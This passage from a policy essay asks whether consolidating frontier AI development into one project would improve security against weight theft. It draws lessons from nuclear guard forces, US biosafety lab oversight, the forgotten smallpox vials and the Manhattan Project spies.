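Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are worthless. Bunn found this implausible because many sites employ far more than six, but he accepted that no public data showed which curve was right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode errors could make added guards harmful, and shirking made the problem worse, but overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire. A simulation can show that these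 effects are possible, but it can't measure how strong they are at a real site.

Bunn added that an organisation that needs more guards quickly may overwork the ones it has, check new recruits less thoroughly or hold down pay. He cited evidence that all of this had happened at some American nuclear power plants after regulators ordered tighter security. A single AI project that tripled its staff to beat China would face similar pressure.

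Larger guard forces also have advantages. With enough people, a site can require two to be present for any critical task, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes. A traitor who could be disastrous in a gun battle with five defenders may make little difference with twenty.

The last point doesn't apply to model weights. Nineteen honest engineers can't stop a twentieth from copying the file just by outnumbering him, so each person with access adds to the danger unless copying requires someone else's approval. But many security staff don't need that access. A project can hire analysts to watch its networks without letting them open the weights, which adds protection without adding many potential thieves. Security staff aren't all trustworthy, however. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded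 sites outside the nuclear industry.

Bunn also objected to calling a guard force effective without naming the attackers. American nuclear sites must be able to defeat a specified number of attackers with specified abilities, and the government tests them with mock assaults. RAND's security levels similarly define protection by the attacker it should stop. A government could have skilled teams try to break into either one developer or five, then compare the results. This would provide better evidence about the value of merging than anyone has now.

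### Laboratories that nobody counted

The number of American laboratories that handle dangerous germs rose quickly after somebody posted letters containing anthrax in 2001. Federal and state agencies, universities and companies built new ones to develop treatments and study threats. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined laboratories at the two highest of the four biosafety levels, the third for germs such as anthrax and the fourth for viruses such as Ebola.

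GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking this growth or assessing the total risk. Officials knew how many laboratories operated at biosafety level 4 but not how many operated at level 3. Several agencies had paid for new buildings over multiple budget years, each considering its own needs. As a result, nobody could tell whether the country had too many laboratories, too few, or more than it could run safely.

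In *High-Containment Laboratories*, her testimony to Congress the day after GAO released its report, Kingsbury (2009) described the overall safety record as good, with rare accidents that mostly came from human error or failures of equipment and management. GAO did not conclude that more laboratories had caused more accidents. But Kingsbury wanted oversight to grow with the number of laboratories, and GAO recommended that a single body assess how many the country needed and their combined risk.

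The most serious case appears to have come from an established laboratory rather than a newcomer. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases was the sole culprit in the anthrax attacks, which came before the expansion. A rule that allowed only long-standing, well-funded institutions to keep anthrax would not have excluded this government laboratory. Vetting might not have helped much either, since Kingsbury cited a federal advisory board's finding that there was little evidence that screening programmes for laboratory staff are effective.

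Germs are more like model weights than uranium is, because they can multiply. A scientist can take a tiny sample and grow more elsewhere without visibly reducing the original stock, which helps explain why GAO found inventories hard to control. But a germ that escapes by accident can infect people, while leaked weights do nothing until somebody runs them. Anthrax also occurs in nature, so people could still have obtained it even if every laboratory had closed.

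The clearest parallel in AI is that nobody has a full list of who holds model weights. Without one, a government could limit frontier developers to three and still not know whether five organisations or thirty had copies of their models.

### The smallpox that stayed behind

The most ambitious attempt to reduce the number of holders involved the smallpox virus. After vaccination campaigns eradicated the disease, the World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The American collection is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is now at a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

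In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox virus, which appeared to date from the 1950s. The CDC tested the vials and found that two contained virus that could still grow. Officially, there had been only two holders of smallpox virus for about thirty years, but there had been at least three, and the third did not know it had the virus.

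Every laboratory that gave up its samples still removed a place where an accident or theft could have happened. There is no sign that anybody misused the forgotten vials, but nobody was guarding them as smallpox. When a government or a company reduces its list of holders, the copies left off the list may get less protection than the ones on it.

Deleting weights poses the same problem. An organisation that agrees to give up its copy may have others in backups, on old research machines or in a compressed version that an engineer made for a test. Unlike forgotten virus samples, forgotten copies of weights can be made useless without anyone finding them. If the developer encrypts every copy and keeps the key on a few secure devices, destroying the key makes the copies unreadable, as long as nobody has saved an unencrypted one.

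Limiting smallpox to two collections also offers less protection once people can recreate the virus. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Guarding the two collections doesn't prevent someone with enough skill from attempting the same with smallpox. Similarly, securing a model's weights doesn't stop a rival from training an equally capable model.

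WHO settled on two collections of smallpox virus instead of one, presumably because neither superpower would have trusted the other with the only supply. A global AI project would face the same difficulty. One commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* hoped that governments would have no reason to steal from a project they shared. Another expected them to pass what they learned to their own secret projects.

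### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which people most often suggest as a model for a single AI project, had several spies in it. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its leaders limited what each worker was told, but the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

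Fuchs had started spying in 1941, while working on Britain's separate bomb project, and reached Los Alamos in 1944 with a group of British scientists. Combining the two countries' efforts brought him closer to the most valuable secrets. A merged AI project would also take on its predecessors' employees, including any whom a foreign government had already recruited. If a spy from the least careful company gained access to the merged project's best model, the merger would have made the leak more serious.

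It is harder to say whether one large project attracted more spying than several small ones would have. Soviet intelligence made the American bomb a high priority, which fits Forethought's concern about stronger attacks. But it was already collecting secrets from the British project before the American one was fully under way, so smaller projects were not safe either.

The spying continued after the war. Sagan said in a Stanford News interview, *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, that both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore had had serious cases in which foreign agencies got insiders to reveal nuclear weapons secrets. He added that an event that is unlikely on any given day can become likely over many years. If a laboratory had a one in 10,000 chance of such a case each day, it would have a 31 percent chance of at least one within ten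 years. Both points matter for any proposal to put a single AI project inside the nuclear laboratories because of their experience with secrets.

The bomb spies stole knowledge rather than a finished product. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, build factories and test a design, which took four years after the war. Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model could run it as soon as they had enough computing power. But the thief would have to copy the weights out, because no one can memorise a trillion numbers the way a physicist could memorise the design of a bomb. A limit on outgoing data would not stop an engineer from describing how to train the next model, just as it would not have stopped Fuchs.
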